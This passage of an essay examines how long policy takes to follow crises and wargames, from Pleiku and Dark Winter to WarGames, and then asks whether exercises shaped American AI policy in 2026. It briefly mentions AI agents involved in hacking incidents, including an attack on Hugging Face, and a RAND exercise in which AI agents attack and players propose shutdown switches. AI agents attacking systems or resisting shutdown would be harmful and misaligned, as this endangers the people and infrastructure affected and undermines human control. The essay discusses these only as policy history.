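| *Crisis:* Pleiku attack, February 1965 | Sustained bombing, March 1965 | Under 1 | Bombing plans from 1964 |
| *Crisis:* Anthrax letters, fall 2001 | Smallpox vaccine order, November 2001 | About 2 | Dark Winter and the September 11 attacks |
| *Crisis:* COVID-19 reports, December 2019 | $8.3 billion in emergency funding, March 2020 | 2 | – |

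Policy followed the crises faster than it followed the exercises, but the lags depend a lot on which policy one counts. The comparison omits Proud Prophet because no dated order can be traced to it. It counts the vaccine order of November 2001 twice because the order could be attributed to either Dark Winter or the anthrax letters. The shortest lags are the weakest evidence that an event led to a policy, because a government can rarely devise, draft and approve a policy within a month. When it acts that quickly, someone has usually prepared the policy beforehand.

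In several of the real crises, the proposal came before the crisis. Bundy's team had drafted its recommendation before the attack at Pleiku. The United States had proposed better emergency communications at disarmament talks in April 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis. During that crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, which made the idea urgent and gave both governments a strong reason to set up a direct line.

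Exercises can therefore be useful even when nothing changes for years. They can produce a plan, or persuade a few officials of its value, before a crisis makes everyone else willing to act. Dark Winter may have worked this way. Exercises can also take place before anyone is hurt, an advantage the table doesn't show. A policy change that takes five years can still be in time if the danger comes later.

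Officials can also learn the wrong lesson from a real crisis. Many of McNamara's civilian advisers believed that Kennedy had won in Cuba through careful, limited pressure, and they expected the same approach to work on North Vietnam. Not all of them knew that Kennedy had also secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. The Sigma players found that limited pressure failed, but the officials trusted what they thought they had learned from Cuba over the results of the games.

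Even a film can change policy if officials have no settled view of its subject. In June 1983 Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Schneider says the film led to the government's first review of its vulnerability to hackers, and Reagan signed a directive on computer security in September 1984. The film is easier to connect to a policy than anything Reagan may have heard about Proud Prophet, a wargame the Pentagon also ran in June 1983.

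### Exercises and American AI policy in 2026

No American law, executive order or budget on AI is publicly known to have resulted from an exercise. The classified Situation Room exercises that Jake Sullivan described had the best chance of influencing policy, because the responsible departments took part. A decision could have followed without outsiders knowing. RAND's reports list what players wanted, which is only a first step toward policy.

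The shift in American AI policy in 2026 has more obvious causes than wargames or tabletop exercises. New models became much better at hacking, and companies disclosed incidents involving AI agents. After the attack on Hugging Face, senators could ask the company what had happened instead of having to trust a scenario writer or a referee, the people LeMay blamed in 1964.

Officials who had played through an attack by AI agents may have understood these incidents sooner, but that alone would not mean an exercise caused a new policy.

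A policy that resembles an exercise's recommendations is not enough to show influence either. The bipartisan kill-switch proposal resembles the shutdown switches that some of RAND's Robot Insurgency players suggested in 2025, but the idea was already in circulation. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill with a shutdown requirement, though the governor vetoed it.

A more specific measure, such as the back channel to Beijing that Robot Insurgency's players wanted, would be better evidence that an exercise had influenced policy, because a hacking incident by itself would more naturally lead to security testing or faster software repairs. If the United States opened such a channel and the planning papers cited the exercise, RAND would have a good claim to some of the credit.

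AI companies are preparing for the next disaster, and agencies that send officials to exercises could do the same by writing down the proposals that come out of each exercise, with the date and the reasons. If an incident later made one of those proposals popular, the agency would have a draft ready, and historians could trace it back to the exercise.
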